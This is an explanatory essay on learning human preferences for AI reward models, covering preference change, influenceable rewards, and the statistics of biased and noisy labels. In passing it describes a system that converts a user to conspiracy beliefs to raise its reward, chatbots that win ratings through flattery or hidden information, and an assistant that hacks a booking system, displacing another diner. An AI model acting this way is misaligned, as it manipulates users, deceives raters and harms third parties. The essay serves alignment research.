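The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that careful reflection cannot tell a person in advance how much some experiences will be worth to her. An experience can teach her something she could not have learned in any other way, and it can also change what she cares about most. Having a first child may do both. To choose rationally in the standard way, a person needs to assign a value to each outcome. Paul holds that much of the value of becoming a parent lies in what it is like for the particular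 person, who cannot know this beforehand and so cannot assign that value.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has developed a leading reply, which treats not knowing one's own future values as just another kind of uncertainty. A person can estimate the probabilities of having different future values from reports by similar people who have already made the choice. In an invented example, a man is deciding whether to live with a care robot. Among similar people who did so, 70% value the new life at 10 compared with their old one, and 30% at −20. The expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so he should accept, though only just.

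Paul objects that someone who decides this way sets aside her own perspective on her life in favour of statistics about others. This matters less to a developer than to a prospective parent, because a reward model is already a statistical prediction of what people want. Two other problems matter more. Nobody can report on a situation that has not yet occurred, so the method has no data where hypothetical queries are most needed. The experience has also changed the people who report on it. If living with the robot made 70% of them less attached to human company, their high ratings reflect that change, and the man may not want to become like them.

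Pettigrew later suggested choosing by a weighted average of what a person's past, present and future selves value. If the man's present self values the new life at −8 and his future self values it at 10, equal weights give 1, but a weight of 60% on the present self gives −0.8. The decision then depends on the weights, and neither self can choose them neutrally.

### What patients want before and after they fall ill

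Doctors ask people what treatment they would want if they became seriously ill, so medicine has evidence on judgments made in advance. In *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, Auriemma, Nguyen and colleagues (2014) reviewed studies that had asked the same people more than once. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Preferences were more stable among hospital patients and seriously ill outpatients than among older people without a serious illness, and refusals of treatment were more stable than requests for it.

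Advance choices are therefore far from random, but a hospital that always followed them would sometimes give people treatment they no longer wanted, or withhold treatment they had come to want. The evidence also mostly concerns consistency rather than validity, since many patients in these studies were still answering questions about states worse than their own.

People's judgments can change in a predictable direction. Fried, Byers and colleagues (2006) repeatedly questioned 226 older people with advanced illness for up to two years. Over time, participants became more willing to accept treatment that would leave them disabled, especially those whose own abilities had declined. Wilson and Gilbert would expect this if healthy people underestimate how well they will cope, in which case the later judgment corrects a mistake.

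*Context Changes Choices* (Ditto, Jacobson and colleagues, 2006), however, found that older people wanted less life-sustaining treatment shortly after a hospital stay than before it. Several months later, their preferences had returned almost to the original level. So the preferences people stated soonest after being patients didn't last. Someone who treated the most recent judgment as the best one would have acted on a temporary change, and a refusal of resuscitation can't be revised after it has taken effect.

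So it matters how long a change in preference lasts and what caused it. A patient who adapts to a wheelchair has learned something about life in one, but a patient who refuses treatment because she is exhausted may have learned little that she would still believe a month later. Questionnaire answers look alike in both cases, and participants in the kidney studies could likewise have changed their answers through either reflection or fatigue.

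### When the situation has changed the judge

Armstrong adds that a person's judgment from inside a situation can depend on how they came to be in it. A rich woman says that if she were poor she would save carefully, but if she did become poor she would spend what she had. Her preferences once poor might differ depending on whether the cause was medical bankruptcy, alcoholism or a bad investment, so it is hard to treat any one of them as her genuine preference. An AI system that could influence which of these happened would be influencing the values it was supposed to learn.

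Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, formalized this problem with a model in which the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, θ, and the AI system's actions can change θ. A single action can therefore be good by the person's standards beforehand and bad by their standards afterward.

In their central example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, and rates the first exposure at −100. Exposure turns him into a believer who rates further exposure at 100. If doing nothing scores 0, two exposures add up to 0 and three add up to 100. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings, each made at the time, will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. A system that goes only by Bob's final judgment has a reason to convert him even in a single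 step, because only the converted Bob's judgment counts.

Going by the initial judgment does not solve the problem. If Bob is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one and pull him back if he starts to doubt. Periodic retraining may not help, since he will keep asking for more of the same. The initial judgment can also lead a system to change someone in ways he will hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would be miserable as one. A system that serves his initial ambition would encourage him to become a poet and to remain one long after he has stopped wanting it.

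Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment and find a fault in each:

| Notion | Whose judgment counts | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment, about that moment | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person as she ends up, about everything | Rewards any influence that wins her approval |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Can lock in her early views or push her into a life she will hate |
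| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the system | Cannot help her improve on that course, and can still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the system leaves the course of her preferences unchanged | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Less capable, and can still choose clickbait |
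| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to decide which set is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences she could come to have | Often permits only doing nothing |

According to Carroll and colleagues, training chatbots on human comparisons usually resembles the final-reward notion, because raters judge a reply after reading it. A chatbot can then get better ratings by flattering raters, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Hindsight feedback from a separate simulator removes one such opportunity, but it protects less against a product that gradually changes what its users value.

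The examples are small and invented, but each only needs to show that a notion can fail. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system knows all of the person's possible reward functions exactly. This strengthens their conclusion, because even a developer with perfect labels from before and after the change would have to choose between them.

They also show that the same influence can seem desirable when the story changes but the mathematics doesn't. Bob's numbers would also fit a man who hates his first weeks of exercise, comes to love it, and is glad that a coach pushed him. Most people would side with Bob's earlier self in the conspiracy case and with the man's later self in the exercise case. Because the ratings are identical, the difference must come from something they leave out, such as whether the change rested on true beliefs or whether the person had agreed to be pushed.

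Alice, another of the paper's characters, asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger. Unlike the early Bob, she made her first judgment with exactly this conflict in mind, which is a reason to follow it. But people sometimes outgrow their resolutions, and the assistant can't tell from the request alone whether she has changed her mind or is just hungry.

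### Staying away from ambiguous situations

Of the eight notions, ParetoUD is the most cautious. It allows a policy only if every possible version of the person would find it at least as good as having no system at all:

expected reward(policy, θ) ≥ expected reward(doing nothing, θ), for every θ

Among the policies that pass, it picks one where no other passing policy would be better for one version of the person without being worse for another. It would allow a tutor that every version of a student is glad to have had. It never allows converting Bob or pushing the reluctant man into exercise, because in each case the man's earlier self objects.

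In *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*, Armstrong applies a similar caution to whole situations, using the example of a race of beings bred to enjoy slavery. People's strong preference against slavery depends on its usual association with suffering, coercion and a wish to be free, which doesn't hold for willing slaves. Armstrong sees no point in freeing such beings against their will, and finds it unclear whether anyone should alter their desires. But he thinks there is good reason not to create them when robots without consciousness could do the work. His rule is that a situation gets an automatic penalty, which other considerations can outweigh, when the associations behind a strong preference no longer hold.

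The rule concerns moral ambiguity, not how much a situation differs from today's world. A world with spaceships and uploaded minds, where people kept today's morality, would be very different but not ambiguous, and Armstrong describes it as today's world "with lasers". If uploading lost so much that it was unclear whether the uploads were still people, he would avoid it without first working out what human preferences imply about them.

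One commenter gave a statistical argument for the penalty. A system that picks the option with the highest estimated value tends to pick one that it has overrated. Suppose the system knows that an ordinary future is worth 10. There are also 50 ambiguous futures, each actually worth 5, which the system estimates with errors that have a standard deviation of 5. The highest of the 50 estimates will be about 16 on average, so the system will usually choose an ambiguous future and get 5 instead of 10. If it subtracts 7 from every ambiguous estimate, the highest falls to about 9, and the system usually chooses the ordinary future. The commenter added that a system that kept track of its full uncertainty, instead of a single estimate for each future, would not need a separate rule.

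The rule can also lead the system to reject good futures. In the same example, if one of the ambiguous futures were really worth 15, the penalty would lower its average estimate to 8, and the system would usually pass it up. Armstrong admits that he is adding "an explicit level of status quo bias", and that the person whose values the system is learning may not share it. He gives sexuality and gender as areas where old associations have broken down or are breaking down. He thinks people can have preferences about their own moral change that would override the penalty in such cases. However, a system that learned from people without such preferences would treat these changes as something to avoid, even if those people would later have been glad of them.

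Another commenter asked what the rule would imply for a happy society with no concept of liberty. Its members would presumably have to avoid becoming like us. Armstrong accepted that the result depends on whose values come first, because he aims to work out the values of actual people. The commenter eventually agreed that some bias towards the status quo is justified.

Avoiding ambiguous situations is most useful before anyone has entered one. It would have been a reason not to run a game that might evolve sentient creatures, but it does not help the player decide what to do once the creatures exist. A system also has to recognise the ambiguity in advance. Disagreement among hypothetical answers could be a warning sign, although people also waver over close decisions that are not morally strange, such as which of two patients should get a kidney.

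### Limits on how a system may change people

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that a rule requiring improvement by every standard would often recommend doing nothing. Systems that interact with people for a long time will change their preferences anyway, so Kanwal and Tran propose to regulate the change by letting a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within five constraints. The system should not persistently set her immediate wants against her deeper commitments, change her preferences too much or too quickly, or increase the factual errors on which they rest. She should endorse the course of events when she looks back on it. When the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

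The second constraint alone would allow converting Bob, since the converted Bob endorses what happened. The rule about factual errors would block it, as long as the system can identify the conspiracy theories as false. Derek's career as a poet would fail the second constraint because he ends up hating it. The case of the woman with the imitation of her husband is harder because she knows it is a chatbot and endorses the result. The decision may depend on how much the chatbot has changed her.

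Kanwal and Tran measure this against a baseline policy. If Δ(t) is the distance at time t between her expected preferences under the system and under the baseline, then

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t

where B is a total budget for influence and δ is the largest difference allowed at any one time. Because the sum keeps growing, a small but permanent change eventually exhausts any fixed budget. If a language tutor leaves a student with a lasting love of French novels, and this counts as a distance of 1, a budget of 10 runs out after ten periods. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline in education could be a human tutor, who might have had the same effect. They also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention suits cases of manipulation but not of addiction, where leaving someone's preferences alone may preserve the harm.

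The proposal is a sketch without experiments, and it leaves open how to measure the distance, which baseline to use and how large the limits should be. Kanwal and Tran say designers have to make these choices openly. Designers could make them by asking users beforehand how much they would let a companion chatbot change them, but for most people that would be another hypothetical question about an unfamiliar situation.

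## What unreliable answers do to a learned reward

Even after deciding whose judgment should count, a developer has to learn that judgment from imperfect answers. Random mistakes slow learning, and bias can lead to the wrong reward. How much harm either does depends on the learning method's assumptions about the people answering.

### Value, bias and random error

The usual model is the Bradley–Terry formula with one extra number, a fixed reliability parameter β:

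P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r(A) − r(B)))

If β is 0, the person picks at random, and if it is large, she almost always picks the option with the higher reward. When one option's reward is higher by 1, she chooses it 73% of the time if β is 1 and 95% of the time if β is 3. The plain Bradley–Terry model sets β to 1 (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023).

A person who follows this formula makes mistakes, but she never leans the wrong way. In every situation she chooses the better option more than half the time, so enough labels will always reveal it. To describe people who do lean the wrong way, we can write

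judged value of A = r(A) + b(A, s) + ε

Here r(A) is the option's true value to the person, b(A, s) is a bias that depends on the option and the situation s, and ε is a random error that differs each time she answers. If she picks the option with the higher judged value, and the random errors have the distribution that the logistic model assumes, then

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r(A) − r(B) + b(A, s) − b(B, s)))

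where β is larger when the random errors are smaller. A bias that is the same for both options cancels out and leaves the usual model. If the bias favours the worse option by more than the gap in true value, most answers are wrong.

Hypothetical bias belongs in b. If people state k times what they would really pay, then b is (k − 1) times the true value. Impact bias also belongs in b, and it differs between options when people would adapt to one but not the other. If people construct their preferences when asked, then wording and order shift b, and considerations that happen to come to mind add to ε. On the strongest version of that view, r(A) does not exist before the question is asked, so the equation has no true value. When someone has no real opinion (a non-attitude), their answer contains only ε.

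The learner cannot separate β from the rewards using labels alone, because doubling β and halving every reward leaves its predicted choices unchanged. The survey notes that researchers can identify β only with a calibration reward, a reward function they already know.

Suppose people choose the safer of two robot behaviours only 60% of the time. The gap in value may be small, about 0.4 if β is 1. Or it may be 2.2, which would produce 90% agreement in a familiar situation where β is 1, while people judge this unfamiliar one with a β of only 0.18. A learner that assumes β is 1 everywhere will estimate the gap at 0.4, and may choose the dangerous behaviour in return for a convenience worth 0.5. So random error can make a learner underrate a rare danger even when most people answer correctly.

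### Ten labels that split six to four

Suppose a learner has two hypotheses about what people want, at even odds, and asks a question on which they disagree. One hypothesis favours A and the other favours B. If the learner assumes that each label is right with probability p, then

odds in favour of A = (p / (1 − p))^(labels for A − labels for B)

Suppose ten people choose between A and B, and six choose A. A learner that assumes each person is right 90% of the time gets odds of 9² = 81 to 1 for A, or 98.8% confidence. A learner that assumes 60% accuracy gets odds of 1.5² = 2.25 to 1, or 69%. Both learners have the same labels, so the first is more confident only because it assumes higher accuracy.

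The labels also give reason to doubt this assumption. If people were 90% accurate, ten labels would split six to four, in either direction, only about 1% of the time. At 60% accuracy, they would do so 36% of the time. A learner that began undecided between the two accuracies would end up 70% confident in A. A developer can therefore allow for random error fairly easily if they collect several answers to the same question.

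### A hundred labels that point the wrong way

Now suppose that bias makes 70% of the answers favour the wrong hypothesis. A learner that assumes 70% accuracy and no bias becomes more confident in that hypothesis as labels accumulate. After ten labels, split seven to three, it computes odds of about 30 to 1 for the wrong hypothesis. After 100 labels, split 70 to 30, the odds are (0.7 / 0.3)^40, or about 5 × 10^14 to 1.

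Unlike in the previous example, the problem can't be detected from the labels, because their 70–30 split matches the learner's assumption of 70% accuracy.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) examines errors that come from the condition raters are in while they work. Neural networks often tolerate a lot of random label noise, but these errors lean in a consistent direction on certain kinds of prompt, and raters who work under the same conditions may share them. A reward model is therefore likely to learn the bias. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if bias cuts the share of people who prefer A to B from 70% to 30%, A's learned reward goes from 0.85 above B's to 0.85 below it.

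More data would not remove the raters' bias from the learned reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the reward a learner would reach with no sampling noise and a model of unlimited capacity. If raters tend to prefer replies that agree with their mistaken views, this reward also favours agreement. Training a chatbot against it can then amplify the bias.

Averaging over many people removes only the errors that they do not share. If n people rate an option, and b has a standard deviation of σ_b and is the same for all of them, then

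average squared error = σ_b² + σ_ε² / n

where σ_ε is the standard deviation of each person's random error. With σ_b at 1 and σ_ε at 2, the typical error is 1.41 for four ratings and 1.02 for 100, and no number of ratings brings it below 1. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reaches a parallel result for panels of AI evaluators. An offset that applies to every reply to a prompt does not change which reply the panel selects, but an error that the evaluators share about particular replies survives averaging.

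Keeping a full reward posterior doesn't solve this problem either. A learner that tracks its uncertainty can avoid concluding too quickly from a few good replies with emojis that people like emojis. But if the feedback is systematically biased, the learner will still infer the wrong things, said Anca Dragan, then leading work on AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, in a 2024 talk (*Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*). In one of her examples, a user asks an assistant to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's name with the user's. The user approves because she sees only that she has a reservation.

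### Leaving room for bias

A learner can protect itself by assigning some probability to bias. Suppose it allows a 20% chance that bias has reversed the majority, so that only 30% of labels are right instead of 70%. Let L be (0.7 / 0.3) raised to the majority's lead. Then

odds in favour of the majority's answer = (0.8 L + 0.2) / (0.2 L + 0.8)

As L grows, this approaches 0.8 / 0.2, or four to one. The learner's confidence can therefore never exceed 80%, however many labels arrive.

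| Labels | For the wrong answer | Confidence in it, assuming no bias | Confidence in it, allowing a 20% chance of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 96.7% | 78.0% |
| 20 | 14 | 99.9% | 79.9% |
| 100 | 70 | 1 minus about 2 × 10^−15 | just under 80% |

The learner is still wrong, but it now assigns a meaningful probability to being wrong. Suppose acting on the majority's answer gains 1 if the answer is right and loses 10 if it is wrong. At 80% confidence, the expected result is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, so a cautious system would hold back or ask a person. At odds of 5 × 10^14 to 1 that the answer is right, it would go ahead.

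The 20% has to come from outside the labels, because in this example a biased group and an unbiased group produce the same 70–30 splits. The learner's probability that bias is present therefore stays at exactly 20% after any number of answers. A developer who chose 1% instead would get a ceiling of 99%, and the labels could not show which figure was better.

Sometimes the pattern of answers does reveal a fault. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses a police line-up in which a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. It assumes a 1% chance that the line-up is badly run, in which case 90% of witnesses pick the suspect whether or not he is guilty. If the prior chance of guilt is 50%, three unanimous witnesses raise it to about 94%, but thirteen raise it to only about 52%, because so much agreement would be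 very unlikely in a fair line-up. Under these assumptions, no number of unanimous witnesses can establish guilt with 95% certainty.

Preference queries could fail in a similar way. Suppose a developer asks whether a household robot should abandon its chores to help a neighbour, and 98% of people say yes, although similar questions usually divide people. The agreement may be real, or the question may have made "yes" sound like the only decent answer. The learner should become less sure that the labels reflect what people want, but only if the developer has some idea of how much people normally disagree.

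### When the learner has the wrong model of the person

A model of the person is *misspecified* when it does not match how she behaves. No model of human behaviour is perfect, so it matters whether small mismatches do much harm.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied learners that infer a reward from demonstrations, where the same problem arises. They first show that for any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes and would have been likely to produce that data, but for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong. This person departs from the learner's assumptions only at the exact actions in the data. An example would be something like a driver who often turns the wheel by exactly 3.2 degrees but hardly ever by 3.1 or 3.3,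 so Hong and colleagues doubt that such a case will occur in practice.

Their second result is a guarantee:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the model of the person

The right-hand side averages, over the situations the person actually encounters, how far the learner's predicted probabilities are from the real ones. c is larger when behaviour changes more sharply as the reward changes. The guarantee requires the person's behaviour to respond smoothly to her reward. For example, if she already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never lead her to switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that breaks this condition, but in their tests on grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, small errors in the learner's model of the person did not cause large errors in the reward, both for simulated biases and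 for one derived from real people's play.

The guarantee is reassuring for ordinary tasks but does not cover the trolley case that separates the consequentialist and deontological reward functions. Its condition implies that any two reward functions predict different behaviour in every situation, but these two agree in every ordinary case. When only one rare kind of question separates the hypotheses, a model of the person that is accurate on average can still be wrong on that question. The errors in unfamiliar situations may not be small, either.

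A large mismatch between a person's actual bias and the learner's model of it can do more harm than the bias itself. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared learners that knew what kind of bias a simulated person had with learners that always assumed the logistic model of noisy rationality. A learner that knew the bias sometimes inferred the reward better from an irrational person than from a rational one. Assuming the wrong model impaired learning far more than the differences between the biases did. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead, so she walked to a small reward nearby and missed a larger one further off. A learner that assumed she could see both would conclude that the distant reward was not worth much more.

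Unfamiliar options may cause a similar mistake. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who cannot evaluate a cheaper package on its merits. A robot that does not realise this will learn that she likes flashy packaging. In the extreme case, her feedback, as the robot interprets it, is the worst she could have given for her true reward, so the robot updates strongly towards the opposite of what she wants. Someone who can't picture life with a new kind of care robot may choose one that looks like an ordinary appliance instead, and the learner may conclude that she dislikes everything the new robot does.

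### Why a learner seeks out hard questions

The learner's model of the person also determines which questions it asks. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) use the example of a robot learning how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. Under an older method, *volume removal*, which tries to rule out as many hypotheses as possible, the robot asks the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. The answer would halve the remaining range, but no user can see the difference between the two speeds. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a pair of identical options counts as a perfect question under this method.

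They use information gain instead, and write it as a difference between two uncertainties:

information gain = H(answer) − average over rewards w of H(answer | w)

H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about which answer it will get, and the second is the person's uncertainty when she answers. A good question has an answer that the learner can't predict but the person can give with confidence. For two identical options, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero.

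If a learner cannot predict the answer to a two-way question at all, its uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. The expected information gain from asking is that 1 bit minus the person's own uncertainty. If the person is 90% accurate, her uncertainty is 0.469 bits, so the gain is 0.531 bits. At 60% accuracy, her uncertainty is 0.971 bits and the gain is 0.029 bits. A learner that assumes 90% accuracy everywhere will therefore overestimate the gain from an unfamiliar question with a true accuracy of 60% by a factor of about 18.

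This can change which question the learner asks. Suppose it can also ask a familiar question about a preference it is already 80% sure of. If the answer is 90% accurate, this question provides 0.36 bits on average. The learner will instead ask the unfamiliar question, which it estimates at 0.53 bits, although the familiar one actually provides about 12 times as much information.

Information gain worked as Bıyık and colleagues intended when they tested it with people. Fifteen participants answered questions about simulated driving and throwing tasks, and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm reaching past obstacles. Each saw 30 questions, half from each method, in random order. They rated the information-gain questions easier in every task. In the two simulated tasks, the only ones where the researchers checked, they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions. Participants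 had ranked the relevant features beforehand to make their answers more consistent, so they had a clearer idea of what they wanted than someone facing a new moral question.

The method detects difficulty only when the logistic model predicts it, which happens only when two options have nearly equal rewards. In the decisive trolley case, each reward function strongly favours a different track, so the model predicts a firm answer whichever function is right, and the method rates the question as both informative and easy. But the person may be torn. Worse, she may answer confidently and wrongly, because the bias affects everyone who reads the same description. She then shows no hesitation or inconsistency that could alert the learner, and a single label can move the learner's odds to nine to one against what she wants. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is only as good as its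 model of the human.

Research on query selection suggests that this attraction to poorly understood regions is a problem. In simulations of a person and a robot, *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) estimates that reducing the error in predicted preferences to 10% took 958 random queries, 563 queries chosen for information gain, or 413 chosen by a method that concentrates on unresolved boundaries between preferences. The paper's explanation is that choosing queries for information gain can favour regions with little data, where the hypotheses disagree only because they extrapolate differently. ReQueST also reaches such regions because it searches for unfamiliar behaviour.

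If the learner's model is wrong, choosing questions for their informativeness can work worse than choosing them at random. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) tested this on a curve-fitting problem where the true relationship was too complex for the learner's model. The learner did worse than random selection when it gave a question's informativeness much more weight than its typicality. The experiment isolates this mechanism, but it involved no people.

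Like the ReQueST results, most of the evidence for clever query selection comes from simulated users. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review finding that researchers had tested fewer than half of the preference-learning algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 on people other than themselves.

### Letting people say they don't know

When people must choose an option, even an unsure answer is recorded as a preference. *Projective Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2020) notes that a user who should say "I do not know" may give an arbitrary answer instead. Bıyık and colleagues offer an "About Equal" button, which they model with δ, the smallest difference in reward that a person can perceive. Under their model with δ at 1, a person would press the button 46% of the time when the options are equally good and 10% of the time when one option's reward is higher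 by 3. In their simulations, the button reduced the number of wrong answers.

This remedy needs only the answers and an estimate of δ, which the learner can infer for each user. But someone who says that two tracks are about equal has given evidence that the gap in value is small, whereas "I don't know" is compatible with a gap of any size. Recording both answers in the same way will teach the system that unfamiliar questions don't matter much, so it is better to offer separate buttons. Separate buttons don't help when a person is sure of a wrong answer.

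### Estimating reliability for each question

The learner could also give each question its own β. The survey describes versions in which reliability depends on the query and the person. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) uses a similar idea to choose questions, with a model of the person that steers the learner towards comparisons she can answer confidently.

Estimating how reliable people's answers are requires separate data. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) uses a calibration phase, in which the researchers give people a known reward function, ask for feedback according to it, and fit β to the answers. This measures how accurately someone applies a standard she has been given, but it may be a poor measure of how accurately she works out her own standard in an unfamiliar situation.

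Asking people the same question twice helps a developer estimate how accurate their answers are. If 50 people answer a question twice, without remembering their first answer, about 41 will repeat themselves if they are 90% accurate and about 26 if they are 60% accurate, so even a small test can tell these cases apart. Dropping a question because of low accuracy would be a mistake if it is the only one that separates two hypotheses. At 60% accuracy, a learner needs roughly 27 labels on average to reach the odds that one label at 90% accuracy would give, which is a small number for an important question.

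The calculation assumes that the errors are random. A learner that treats consistency as accuracy will give too much weight to people who share a bias.

### Asking in different words

Repeating a question measures the random error ε, and asking it in different words to randomly assigned groups can reveal part of the systematic bias b. If 70% choose A under one wording and 45% choose it under another with the same meaning, and each group has a few hundred people, at least one wording has shifted the answers.

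The developer still doesn't know which group is closer to the truth, but she can use the spread between versions to set the learner's allowance for bias instead of choosing 20% arbitrarily. The spread gives only a lower limit on the bias, because it doesn't include bias that affects all the versions equally, such as bias from the absence of real consequences.

### Directing people's attention

Some errors arise because people overlook part of what they are judging. Merker and colleagues model this by replacing the single β with a separate one for each feature in each question. In their coffee-carrying task, a user who ignores how close the mug comes to a person has a β of 0 for that feature, and the learner draws no conclusion about it from her answer. The robot explains what it is unsure about in order to raise that β.

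Merker and colleagues tested this on 12 people, who each answered ten questions for each of two tasks under four conditions. The conditions varied whether the robot gave such explanations and whether it started from a corrected estimate that discarded what earlier teaching had got wrong. Both changes significantly improved the learned reward, and their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload. The questions were hypothetical, and the researchers showed them in simulation because arbitrary movements by the robot would have been unsafe, and a safety filter would have hidden the bad behaviour that the reward model needed to learn from.

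The method needs a list of the relevant features and a correct diagnosis of which ones past teaching did not settle. In the study, the researchers supplied this diagnosis, told participants the four objectives, and showed them examples of good behaviour. The improvement therefore shows that directing people's attention helps them apply a standard they already have.

Focusing on one feature can also make the learned reward worse. In simulations with one neglected feature, the reward learned with explanations improved quickly, peaked, and then declined. The answers gave a lot of information about the neglected feature but none about how to weigh it against the others, so its weight kept growing relative to theirs. Some participants noticed the same problem. One was unsure how much priority to give the feature, and another preferred to balance the features herself. Merker and colleagues suggest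 widening the focus as the learner becomes more certain, but they have not tested this. In an unfamiliar situation, the feature that matters most may also be missing from the list.

### Modelling the bias directly

Bias of a known size can be removed from the reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) does this for an automated evaluator that judges whether an AI agent has completed a task. It measures how often the evaluator passes failed attempts and rejects successful ones on held-out examples, separately for each operating system, and uses these rates to correct the reward. In an invented example, an evaluator passes 30% of failed attempts and rejects 10% of successful ones. If it passes 60% of an agent's attempts, the true success rate is (0.6 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3 − 0.1) = 50%.

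Like an economist's calibration factor, the correction depends on examples with known answers. For human labels, these would be real choices, ratings people gave after living with the result, or judgments from experts the developer trusts. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) describes a way to get more use from a small set of such examples by estimating how much each label affects the reward model's performance. In the paper's experiments, the method detected complex labeller biases. But the developer still needs some labels she trusts, and a situation that has not yet occurred cannot provide them.

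The developer can still look for evidence that is biased in a different way from the hypothetical answers. Suppose those answers favour A, and so do the choices people make in a milder version of the situation that has real consequences. If each source has an independent 20% chance of favouring the wrong option, the odds in favour of A are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, which is 94% confidence. A thousand more hypothetical answers would have left the learner's confidence at 80%. But if the same misconception affects both sources, the second adds nothing, so the developer needs a reason to believe their errors are independent.
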